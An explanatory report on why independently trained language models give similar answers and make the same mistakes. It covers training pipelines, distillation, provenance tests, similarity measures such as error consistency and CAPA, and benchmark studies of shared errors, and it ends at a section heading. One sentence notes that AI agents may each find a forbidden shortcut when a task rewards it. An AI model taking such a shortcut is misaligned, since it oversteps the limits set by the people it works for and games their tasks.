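# Why independently trained AI models converge on similar behavior and errors

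## What independent training means and where similarity could come from

Large language models from different companies often give the same answers, make the same mistakes and misbehave in similar ways, although each company trains its own. For example, in *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories to name a tree in one word, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers. Any of hundreds of familiar trees would have been correct, and in an older survey of American undergraduates only 31% named oak first.

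The resemblance matters in practice because many organisations use models from several providers, the companies or institutes that train models and offer them to others, in the hope that when one model fails another will not. This strategy, called provider diversity, protects them only to the extent that the models fail independently, and independent training does not guarantee that. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, started from separate random values rather than from the same trained weights. Models can meet this definition even if both trained on the same data or one trained on the other's outputs. Their errors can still be correlated, so that knowing where one model failed makes it easier to guess where the other will.

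### How a language model is made

Commercial providers publish little about their training, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, publishes nearly everything about its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each training stage in enough detail to show where two companies could use the same ingredients without sharing a model.

Training starts with a corpus, a very large body of text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 76% of the roughly 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in Olmo 3's main training mix. Academic PDFs, code from GitHub and mathematical web pages supplied nearly all the rest. Anyone can download Common Crawl, so two companies with no contact may train on many of the same pages.

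Independent developers may also select web pages for training in the same way. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents and kept 9.7 billion after filtering and removing duplicates, using filters that closely followed those of an earlier open project, DCLM. A small classifier then scored each page for quality. Its examples of good text came from public collections, including WildChat, which holds a million logged conversations with ChatGPT, so a page that reads like a chatbot conversation was more likely to score well. To choose the mix of pages, the team trained many very small models on different blends, tested them on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and picked the blend with the best predicted results. This substantially raised the share of science and software pages. Another company tuning its corpus to similar benchmarks would probably raise those shares too.

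Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The network starts with random weights and works through the corpus, and at each step the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the next token a little better. Different companies share this task and usually the architecture too, since nearly all providers build on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The Olmo team follows this with a shorter phase on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering. About 2% of that material consists of reasoning traces, in which a model writes out its work on a problem, from Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini. A last phase, of 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on the model's size, trains the network to handle longer texts. The result is the base model, which in Olmo 3's case has already trained on outputs from other developers'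 models.

A base model continues text and follows instructions unreliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on pairs of an instruction and a desired answer. The smaller of the two Olmo 3 reasoning models was trained on about 2.3 million such examples. Many of the instructions came from public collections, and QwQ and DeepSeek's R1 generated a large part of the answers. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and here the team did it openly. It also deleted answers that mention other developers, which removes the most visible sign of the text's origin but keeps its style and judgements. Developers can reuse post-training recipes as easily as corpora. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a separate project, follows Olmo 3's published procedure, with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000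 preference pairs.

Preference optimization trains a model on such pairs. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form, the developer supplies two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. People or another model can judge which answer is better. The Olmo team used no judge for its reasoning models. It labeled the answer from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family as better and the answer from a much smaller model in the same family as worse. Training therefore favored whatever distinguishes the large model's answers from the small one's. Other developers could use the same pairs, hire raters with similar tastes, or use the same model as a judge.

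In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores instead of ready-made answers. It writes several answers to a prompt, the answers are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a check against the known result for mathematics, a set of tests for code, or another model's rating for open conversation. Olmo 3's method extends GRPO, an algorithm published by DeepSeek researchers that rates each answer against the others in its group. Developers can use the same training stages in different orders. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the steps for several open models, and Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, went through reinforcement learning before DPO, while the Olmo models did the reverse.

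### Three relations between two models

Two products with different names may contain the same model. Resellers put their own brand on other companies' models, and sometimes outsiders cannot tell whose model a product uses. Riley (2026) described such a case in August 2026 in *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha*. A customer who adds a product like that as a second provider cannot be sure it uses a different model from the first.

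Two models may also be relatives, meaning they descend from the same base model. Developers take published weights and train them further, or cut a large model down into a smaller one, as Meta did when it made Llama 3.2 3B from Llama 3.1 8B. This happens across companies and countries. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. The 105 models that named a tree also include relatives: two of the DeepSeek models share a base, and Hermes 3, from another developer, builds on Meta's Llama 3.1. Relatives start from the same trained weights, so their similar behavior needs no further explanation.

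Finally, two companies may each have trained a model from scratch. As far as outsiders know, this is true of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The question is why models trained this way are similar.

Undisclosed ancestry can make related models look independently trained. Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, turned out to derive from Meta's Llama 2 70B, as Zhu and colleagues confirmed by comparing the weights. Their test relies on the fact that a network's internal units have no natural order. If two networks start from separate random values, the hundredth unit of one has no special connection with the hundredth unit of the other, whereas the units of a fine-tuned copy still match those of the original by position. The researchers measure how well the two sets of weights match, shuffle the units of one network many times, and count how often a shuffled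 version matches as well as the unshuffled one. If that almost never happens, the models are very unlikely to have started separately. Shuffling a copy's units after fine-tuning can defeat this test, so the researchers added another that first pairs up units according to how they respond to text.

Both versions need the weights, which most commercial providers keep secret. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that don't need the second model's weights and instead use the order in which the first model saw its training documents. Normally only the first model's developer has that record, and the tests are expensive to run. Everyone else has to rely on behaviour, which can suggest that two models are related but can't settle whether they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's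 text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong in one public benchmark. Two related Llama models reached 97%. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. Counting that pair as independently trained may mistake a shared origin for convergence.

### Agreement on right answers and shared error

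Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right. Suppose each answers 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and that they err independently and pick among the wrong options at random. Both are right on 81% of the questions and wrong on 1%. They choose the same wrong option on a third of that 1%, so they agree on a little over 81% of the set. If each model's accuracy rises to 98%, agreement rises to 96%, even though their errors are still independent. Rising agreement between leading models may therefore reflect only their rising accuracy.

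Shared wrong answers reveal more about similarity than shared right answers. Two models share an error when they give the same wrong answer to a question. Agreement when both are wrong is the share of such errors among the questions that both models miss. On four-option questions, models choosing at random among the wrong options would agree on one third of these. That figure is a null baseline, meaning the similarity expected if the effect under study were absent. Random choice sets the baseline too low, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting and a well-written one misleads both people and models. Errors in the answer key are a worse problem, because they cause two correct answers to be recorded as a shared error.

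Accuracy cannot explain why models agree on questions without a right answer. Knowing more about trees does not make oak a better reply than birch, so the 95% must have another cause. The measure for these questions is how often models give the modal answer, the one a group of models gives most often. Equal shares for every tree would be a poor baseline here too, because people have favourites. The survey figure of 31% is better, though it describes American students of about 2004, while the models trained on text from all over the English-speaking web. The gap between 31% and 95% is probably too large for that difference to explain.

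Misconduct by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) falls between these cases. A forbidden shortcut is clearly wrong, but agents with nothing in common may each find it if the task rewards it.

### Candidate causes

Each of the following could make independently trained models alike. The right-hand column gives an observation that would favour one cause over its rivals.

| Candidate cause | What would set it apart |
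|---|---|
| Companies train on many of the same web pages. | Base models are alike before any post-training, and two models that one team trains on separate corpora come out less alike than two trained on one corpus. |
| Companies use the same post-training methods and data. | Base models differ while the assistants made from them resemble each other, and the resemblance grows at a particular post-training stage. |
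| One company distills another company's model. | The later model reproduces the oddities of one particular earlier model, and begins to do so only after that model's release. |
| Companies aim at the same benchmarks and at the same preferences of users and raters. | Models are most alike on the tasks and answer styles that public rankings reward, and less alike elsewhere. |
| Companies build networks with similar architectures. | Networks of different design agree less than networks of the same design after training on the same data. |
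| Networks approach a common solution as they grow. | Similarity rises with size, at equal accuracy, even between models without common data or post-training. It also appears in their representations, the lists of numbers by which a network encodes an input internally. |
| Some questions are hard, misleading or faulty for everyone. | People and unrelated programs make the same mistake, and it disappears when someone corrects or rewords the question. |

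In practice, these causes occur together. Olmo 3, for example, combines public web text, a filter trained on ChatGPT conversations, a corpus mix tuned to benchmarks, and post-training on answers from QwQ and R1. Web pages increasingly contain text that chatbots wrote, so a company can train on another company's outputs without intending to distill a model. Larger models also usually get more data and more elaborate post-training, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. Data on finished commercial models can show that two systems are alike, but rarely which of these ingredients made them so. Identifying the cause requires changing one ingredient while holding the others fixed, or following a single model from one stage of training to the next.

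Even when similarity rises clearly at one training stage, that stage may not be its source. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) give two possible explanations for similarity that appears after SFT: fine-tuning may have introduced it, or the base model may already have leaned towards the same answers, and learning to follow instructions brought them out. Researchers have to examine the base model directly to tell which is right, for instance by checking which of several possible answers it already rates most probable.

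Distillation is also hard to detect. A student model that starts from its own random weights counts as independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition, and comparing weights would not reveal the distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports unverified allegations that the two Chinese companies trained newer models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Similar answers alone could not prove the allegations, because every other cause in the table can also produce them.

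## How similarity between models' answers is measured

Suppose two models from different providers answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each scores 80%. Both are right on 720 questions, exactly one is right on 160, and both are wrong on 120. On 72 of those 120, they choose the same wrong option. Four common measures give their similarity as 79.2%, 0.50, 60% and 0.40. The figures differ because the measures define agreement differently and make different allowances for chance.

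### Raw agreement and error consistency

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, here (720 + 72) / 1,000 = 79.2%. It requires no answer key, and a customer can use it to estimate how often a second model will give the same answer as the first. But it rises with accuracy. Two independent models that were each 80% accurate and picked at random among the wrong options when they erred would agree on 65.3% of the questions.

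Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed it for testing whether image-recognition networks fail on the same pictures as people do. It considers only whether each answer is right or wrong. The observed overlap is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, here (720 + 120) / 1,000 = 0.84. Two independent models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would overlap by chance on this share:

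expected overlap = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

At 80% each, that is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The score is the part of the possible excess over chance that actually occurred:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

This gives 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50. A score of 0 means that the models fail together as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. A negative score means that they fail together less often than that, and a score of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions.

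*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for two equally accurate models, an error consistency score of 0.50 is what we would expect if the second model copied the first on half of the questions and answered the rest independently. The score describes how strongly the models' answers are linked and is not evidence of actual copying. Matching errors also don't prove that two systems work the same way internally. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting programs can use different algorithms and still always produce the same output.

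The copying interpretation fails when accuracies differ. If one model is 95% accurate and another is 60% accurate, their error consistency cannot exceed 0.15, even if the weaker model misses every question the stronger one misses. If only one model makes no errors, the score is 0, and if neither makes any, the formula divides by zero. A low score between a strong model and a weak one is therefore poor evidence of independence.

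Error consistency also treats two different wrong answers as agreement. In the example, the 48 questions where the models gave different wrong answers count as much as the 72 where they gave the same wrong answer. The distinction matters to a customer who compares two models' answers to catch mistakes, because the comparison would reveal only the 48.

### Agreement when both are wrong, and CAPA

In the example, the models agree on 72 / 120 = 60% of the questions that both get wrong, against a chance level of one third. For a question with k options, the chance level is 1 / (k − 1). When the number of options varies, it is the average of this fraction over the questions. In one benchmark that Kim and colleagues used, over 80% of the questions had ten options and the chance level was 0.127, so agreement rates from that benchmark cannot be compared directly with rates from four-option questions.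 For a task in which models rated job applicants, Kim and colleagues instead subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences.

This measure leaves out how often the models fail together. Two models that almost never miss the same question can still score 60%, because the score is based only on the few questions that both miss.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduces chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a similarity measure designed to adjust for accuracy, treat different wrong answers as disagreement, and use the probabilities that models assign to the options as well as their final choices. Raw agreement meets only the second of these requirements, and error consistency meets only the first. Agreement when both models are wrong meets the first two but not the third.

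CAPA keeps the form of error consistency and replaces both of its ingredients. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, then

observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the options of a question. This is the chance that an answer drawn from one model matches an answer drawn from the other. Chance agreement is what two independent models would reach if each put its average probability on the correct option, written m₁ and m₂, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones:

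chance agreement = m₁ × m₂ + (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) × average of 1 / (k − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When a provider does not reveal probabilities, researchers can use hard predictions, which assign 1 to the option the model chose and 0 to the others. In the example, observed agreement is then the raw agreement, 0.792, and chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3 = 0.653, so CAPA is 0.139 / 0.347 = 0.40. For short free-form answers, the recommended version drops the wrong-answer term from chance agreement, because two independent models rarely write the same wrong answer by chance.

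Using probabilities instead of hard predictions matters most when models are unsure. Suppose one model gives the two options of a question probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Comparing hard predictions shows complete disagreement, although the probabilities are nearly identical. With probabilities, the observed agreement is 0.50. If instead one model gives an option 99% and the other gives it 51%, comparing hard predictions shows full agreement, while using probabilities gives 0.51. However, with probabilities, even a model compared with itself scores below 1 whenever it is unsure, so CAPA values with and without probabilities are not interchangeable.

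The table below keeps both models at 80% on 1,000 questions and changes only how their errors coincide.

| Pair of models | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Raw agreement | Error consistency | Agreement when both are wrong | CAPA (hard predictions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 120 | 72 | 79.2% | 0.50 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Errors fall on the same questions, but wrong options are random | 120 | 40 | 76.0% | 0.50 | 33% | 0.31 |
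| Errors fall together only by chance, but wrong options often match | 40 | 24 | 66.4% | 0.00 | 60% | 0.03 |
| Independent, with random wrong options | 40 | 13 | 65.3% | 0.00 | 33% | 0.00 |

Error consistency is the right measure of whether two models fail on the same questions. Agreement when both are wrong is a better measure of whether comparing their answers would expose a joint failure. CAPA combines the two, which is convenient for ranking many pairs of models, but its single score does not show which kind of similarity produced it. A customer may learn most from the plain counts. In the worked example, the first model makes 200 errors, and the second gives the same wrong answer on 72 of those questions, or 36%. An independent model would do so on about 13.

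### What independent models would look like

All of these corrections for chance assume that every question is equally hard and every wrong option equally likely to be chosen, but real tests meet neither condition. Suppose that one third of the 1,000 questions are hard, that each model misses 60% of the hard ones, and that neither ever misses an easy one. Both models then score 80%. If they err independently on the hard questions, both are wrong on 36% of them, or 120 questions. This is the same number as in the worked example, so an error consistency of 0.50 can arise even if the only link between the models is that the same questions are hard for both. If one wrong option attracts three quarters of the errors on each question and the other two split the rest equally, independent models that are both wrong will choose the same wrong option 59% of the time.

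Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together:

probability of a right answer = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, a is how strongly ability affects the result on that question, and Φ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. These predicted probabilities were subtracted from the actual results, and the remainders were correlated for each pair of models. Once the baseline included difficulty, the excess similarity on two public leaderboards shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

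Finding no similarity after adjusting for question difficulty doesn't show that models are independent, because difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers. A question that every model in the sample misses looks hard even if they miss it because they resemble each other. When the researchers fitted their method to OpenAI's models alone, the similarity among those models seemed to vanish, but it reappeared as they added other developers' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

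The choice of baseline therefore depends on the purpose. For a customer who wants to know how often both providers will fail at once, all 120 joint failures count, whether they came from hard questions or overlapping training data. Someone investigating the causes of similarity needs to control for question difficulty first, or they may attribute to shared training the similarity that any two test-takers would show.

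### Open-ended answers: embeddings and surprisal

For a poem or a piece of advice there is no list of options. Researchers usually compare such answers through embeddings. An embedding model converts each text into a list of several hundred or more numbers, arranged so that texts with related content get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists u and v:

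cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning, is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. It is hard to decide how high the value must be to indicate that models are unusually alike.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues that treated similarity values above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues' null baseline was the similarity between answers to different prompts, which has a median of about 0.11. Almost any two answers to the same prompt will score higher than that because they concern the same subject. A fairer baseline is the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time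 as a river and one of time as a thief.

The researchers built this baseline in two ways. For 50 prompts, they grouped the answers by their embeddings and compared answers from different groups. For 15 prompts, they had a language model label each answer's main idea, so that the embeddings used to measure similarity weren't also used to group the answers. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same prompt, the share above 0.8 was two to three times as high, so the better baseline weakened the evidence for convergence but didn't eliminate it.

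This baseline comes only from models' answers, so it includes any chatbot style the models share, and that style cannot count as similarity. Answers from people would show how much of the baseline comes from this shared style. The researchers tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Embeddings also reflect an answer's form as well as its content. When Parikh tried them in a pilot, a model from Baidu's Ernie family looked the most unusual, but only because its answers were long and formatted differently. When limited to one word, it was among the more conventional models. The alternative is to ask for one-word answers and check whether they match exactly, after removing differences in capitalization, plurals and spelling.

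Parikh's score for this is answer-choice surprisal, which expresses how unexpected a model's answers are, given the answers of all the other models. For an answer a, it is

surprisal(a) = −log₂ [ (n + 1) / (N + V) ]

where N is the number of answers that the other models gave to the same prompt, n is how many of those were a, and V is the number of different answers from everyone, including the model itself. Adding 1 to n keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. The unit is the bit, and each additional bit means that the answer is half as likely. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers.

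Suppose ten other models each name a tree eight times, and the 80 answers are 72 oaks, 6 maples and 2 pines. The model under test answers oak six times, maple once and birch once. Adding one to the count for each of the four different trees makes the denominator 84. Each oak scores −log₂(73/84) = 0.20 bits, the maple −log₂(7/84) = 3.58 and the birch −log₂(1/84) = 6.39. The average is 1.40 bits. A model that answered oak all eight times would score 0.19.

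A model can get a high score either by consistently preferring an unusual answer or by varying its answers widely and sometimes landing on a rare one. To separate these cases, Parikh also reports how many different answers a model gives to the same prompt. The score also depends on which models are in the comparison group, and the one-word format affects the ranking. When the models could answer at length, the most common answers mostly stayed the same, but the order of the models from most to least conventional changed considerably.

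Surprisal also measures a model's distance from the whole group rather than from one other model. A simpler way to compare models from two providers is to multiply the shares of responses in which each model gives a particular answer, then add the products for all answers, as in CAPA's observed agreement. If one model always answers "oak" and the other does so in six of eight samples, the result is 0.75. Differences between particular pairs are hard to establish this way. With 96 prompts and eight samples of each, Parikh could not distinguish any pair's similarity from models' general tendency to choose the same few answers.

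### A procedure for comparing two providers

The customer should draw the questions from the work it intends to give the models, and should choose them before seeing any model's answers. A set built from questions that earlier models failed will exaggerate how often models fail together. The questions must also be hard enough for both models to fail sometimes. At 80% accuracy and an error consistency of 0.50, two models both miss 120 of 1,000 questions. At 95% accuracy and the same consistency, they both miss only about 26, and the customer would need roughly 4,600 questions to collect 120 shared misses.

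The similarity score is more precise when the test has more questions. Klein and colleagues recommend estimating the precision with a bootstrap. The analyst draws questions at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original test, and keeps both models' answers to each question together. The analyst then recalculates the score, repeats the process many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. For the worked example, that range is roughly 0.43 to 0.57 with 1,000 questions and 0.29 to 0.71 with 100. A small test would therefore not distinguish a moderately similar pair from a very similar one. When a small test is used on highly accurate models, the bootstrapped scores also tend to be too low.

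Each model also needs to answer each question several times, because a single answer may be right or wrong by chance. Eight to ten samples are usually enough to reveal a persistent error, and the share of samples that chose each option can stand in for the probabilities in CAPA. Beyond that, adding new questions improves an average more than sampling old ones again. Comparing half of one model's answers with the other half shows how closely the model agrees with itself. If models from two providers agree with each other almost that closely, they are of little use as checks on each other.

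The next step is to calculate more than one null baseline, as Jo and colleagues advise. The baseline that uses accuracy alone comes from the formulas above. For a baseline that accounts for difficulty, the customer can run several models from other developers on the same questions and group the questions by how many of those models missed them. Multiplying the two providers' error rates in each group by each other and by the number of questions in the group, then adding up the results, gives the number of joint errors to expect from difficulty alone. The OpenAI experiment illustrates why the other models should be as varied as possible.

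Another baseline accounts for the tendency of many models to favor certain answer letters when unsure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic using a shuffling test. The test takes the questions that both models got wrong and shuffles which wrong answer belongs to which question, so that each model keeps its overall share of As, Bs, Cs and Ds. The baseline is the average agreement over many shuffles. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.38 across pairs, compared with the 0.33 usually assumed for every pair.

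Shuffling works best among questions with the same correct letter, because otherwise some of the shuffled wrong answers land on the correct option and the baseline comes out too low. Habits can have a much larger effect than they do in Ding's data. If the correct answer is D and two models both put 70% of their errors on A, 20% on B and 10% on C, they will give the same answer 54% of the time when both are wrong, even if they have no similarity in what they know. An observed 60% would then be only six points above the baseline.

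A better remedy is to rotate the options and ask each question four times, so that the correct answer appears once under each letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, did this with 24 models and counted a question as correct only if the model was right all four times. A model that guesses by a fixed letter habit passes that test at most once in 256 questions. Wrong answers should be compared by checking whether both models keep choosing the same option text when its letter changes. In a similar test by Ding, with 48 questions and three option orders, the smaller of two OpenAI models kept the same majority answer for only 35% of the questions.

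Several faults in the set-up can make models look more alike than they are:

| Fault | How it creates false similarity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| All questions in a run use the same random seed. | The sampling software draws the same random numbers for every question, which can push many answers towards one letter at once. | Use a separate seed for each answer. |
| Every question follows the same worked examples. | Models may copy the letters of the examples' answers. | Vary the examples, or leave them out. |
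| The scoring program cannot read some replies. | Unreadable replies from both models count as joint errors. | Set them aside and report how many there are. |
| The answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous. | Two correct answers count as a shared error. | Have a person check every question on which both models gave the same "wrong" answer. |
| The comparison includes close relatives. | A few near-copies account for most of the similarity in the group. | Keep one model from each family. |

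These faults are easy to overlook. Ali found that only 1.3% of replies were unreadable, but they affected 217 of the 500 questions. In twelve runs where each answer had its own seed, groups of questions showed no detectable tendency to come out right or wrong together. That tendency appeared in all three runs where the questions shared a seed or a set of examples. Each of those three runs used a single model, but two open models that run on the same software with the same seed could be affected in the same way.

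Finally, the customer should test the models with the settings they will run with in practice. Requesting the same settings does not guarantee that every model will apply them. When Parikh asked for the least random output, 47 of 105 models kept varying their answers as much as before. Most of the models that allow reasoning to be switched off gave more conventional answers with it on, so a comparison made with reasoning off could make two providers look more different than they will be in use.

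## Benchmark records: how often different models make the same mistake

Public leaderboards store each model's answer to every test question, so researchers can count shared errors across hundreds of models without running them. Kim and colleagues used records from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and from Helm, a Stanford project that also tests commercial models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Helm uses four-option questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. Hugging Face uses MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options.

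On Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random choice among the wrong options. On Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, and the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would predict.

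We can also calculate how often two models miss the same question from the other agreement rates that Kim and colleagues published. On Helm, a typical pair of models from different companies agreed on 69% of all questions. Both were wrong on about 16%, and they gave the same wrong answer on about 10%, so a customer who accepted every answer they agreed on would have accepted a wrong one on about one question in ten.

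### What predicts a shared error

Many of the 349 Hugging Face models are related, so they were not trained independently. Kim and colleagues started with the 500 most accurate models on the leaderboard, of which 451 had usable records. They kept every model from major developers and up to five from each person who had fine-tuned someone else's model. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to the pair's agreement when the other features stay the same. The table applies the regression's coefficients to several kinds of pair. A model whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average is roughly in the top sixth of the sample.

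| Pair of models | Predicted agreement when both are wrong, Hugging Face | Predicted agreement when both are wrong, Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, nothing in common | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average accuracy, same company | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Average accuracy, same architecture | 0.47 | no data |
| Both one standard deviation below average accuracy, nothing in common | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Both one standard deviation above average accuracy, nothing in common | 0.45 | 0.74 |

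On Helm, accuracy predicts shared errors much better than company does. Two strong models from different companies share more errors than two average models from the same one. On Hugging Face, company and architecture matter more, and accuracy raises agreement mainly when both models are strong. Once the regression accounts for accuracy, size has almost no effect on agreement there, although two models of similar size agree slightly more than two of very different size. This doesn't fit well with the idea that growth itself makes networks alike, unless growth does so entirely by raising accuracy.

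The standard errors, mostly around 0.001, are probably too small. Each Hugging Face model appears in 348 of the 60,726 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent.

The regression also has no variable for shared ancestry between models, and company names are a poor substitute. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, the pair that matched on 99.87% of their joint errors, were both wrong on about 3,100 of Helm's questions (22%) and gave different wrong answers on only about four of them. Yet the regression treats the two models as products of unconnected companies. The answers alone don't show how many other pairs have an undisclosed connection, and each one makes the regression understate how much the company matters.

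Goel and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using only official releases and comparing only models from different developers. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA, the chance-adjusted score, with the others in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and also within individual subjects. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, did not seem different enough to be an exception. But the answers came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

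Goel and colleagues also disagree with Jo and colleagues about question difficulty. They found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain the trend. Jo and colleagues included difficulty in their baseline, and most of the excess similarity disappeared. Their test is stronger because CAPA's baseline ignores differences in difficulty.

### Questions that every model misses

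*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that all 37 models it examined on MMLU-Pro missed the same 160 questions, about 1.3% of the test. If the models erred independently and the questions were equally hard, the expected number of questions missed by all 37 would be far below one, even if each model missed 60% of the test.

The 37 models did not always choose the same wrong answer to these questions. If they had chosen at random among nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share was spread fairly evenly, from about 23% on some questions to 100% on one. Some of the 160 questions therefore seem merely hard, while others have a wrong answer that nearly every model chooses.

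Bradley also grouped the models by their shared errors. Most commercial models fell on one side and open models on the other, with the Llama models close together. One exception was Llama 3 70B Instruct, whose errors differed from those of every other model, including its base model and its successor. Models with a common ancestor usually make similar errors, but further training can apparently change those errors considerably.

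Newer models still get some of the same questions wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in a mixed set and 6 of 200 from MMLU-Pro, or about 3% each time. That is more than the average correlation between pairs of models would predict, even with only one model per provider. With so few questions, the true MMLU-Pro rate could be anywhere from 1% to 6%. The observed rate is still no lower than Bradley's 1.3%, although 15 models can all miss a question more easily than 37 can. Better models do not seem to have eliminated the questions that every model gets wrong, which would make sense if many of those questions are faulty.

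### Shared errors in recent models

Most of the models in the large leaderboard studies date from 2024 or earlier. Studies of newer models are much smaller, but they also find agreement well above chance.

Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, on 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. GPT-4.1 and Haiku were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10. For Sonnet the figures were 14 and 10, and for Opus 12 and 6. The shuffled baselines predict agreement of only 27% to 38%. The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus, where 12 questions are too few to tell. The models were also confident in their shared mistakes, with GPT-4.1 repeating its main answer in about 85% of its samples and the Claude models in about 78%. Sampling each model several times and discarding unstable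 answers would not have caught most of these errors.

The same pattern appears in models that answer questions about images. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) covers three such models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 nano.

| Source | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 349 open models | 12,032 | 42% | 13% (random choice) |
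| Kim and colleagues, Helm | 71 models from 15 companies | 14,042 | 60% | 33% (random choice) |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models | 46 | 50–71% | 27–38% (shuffled answers) |
| *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* | three image-and-text models | 1,500 | 64–74% | 26–27% (shuffled answers) |

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure. Among 15 models answering legal questions, those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper gives no baseline for this average. The average also seems to cover all the models that failed each question, so it is not directly comparable with the rates for pairs.

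*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often models make the same errors when judging other models' answers. Leading commercial models and smaller open-weight ones chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared their choices with reference labels. On RewardBench, a standard test of this kind, the errors of leading judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among judges from Google's Gemini family. The correlation between a leading judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Some of that drop comes from the gap in accuracy, because a model that makes few errors cannot share many with one that makes a lot. On a second test, where the leading judges were barely more accurate, those from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still shared more errors than the open-weight judges did, but the Gemini judges no longer differed much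 from the open-weight ones. The paper does not identify the cause.

### Forecasting errors and the problem of a common yardstick

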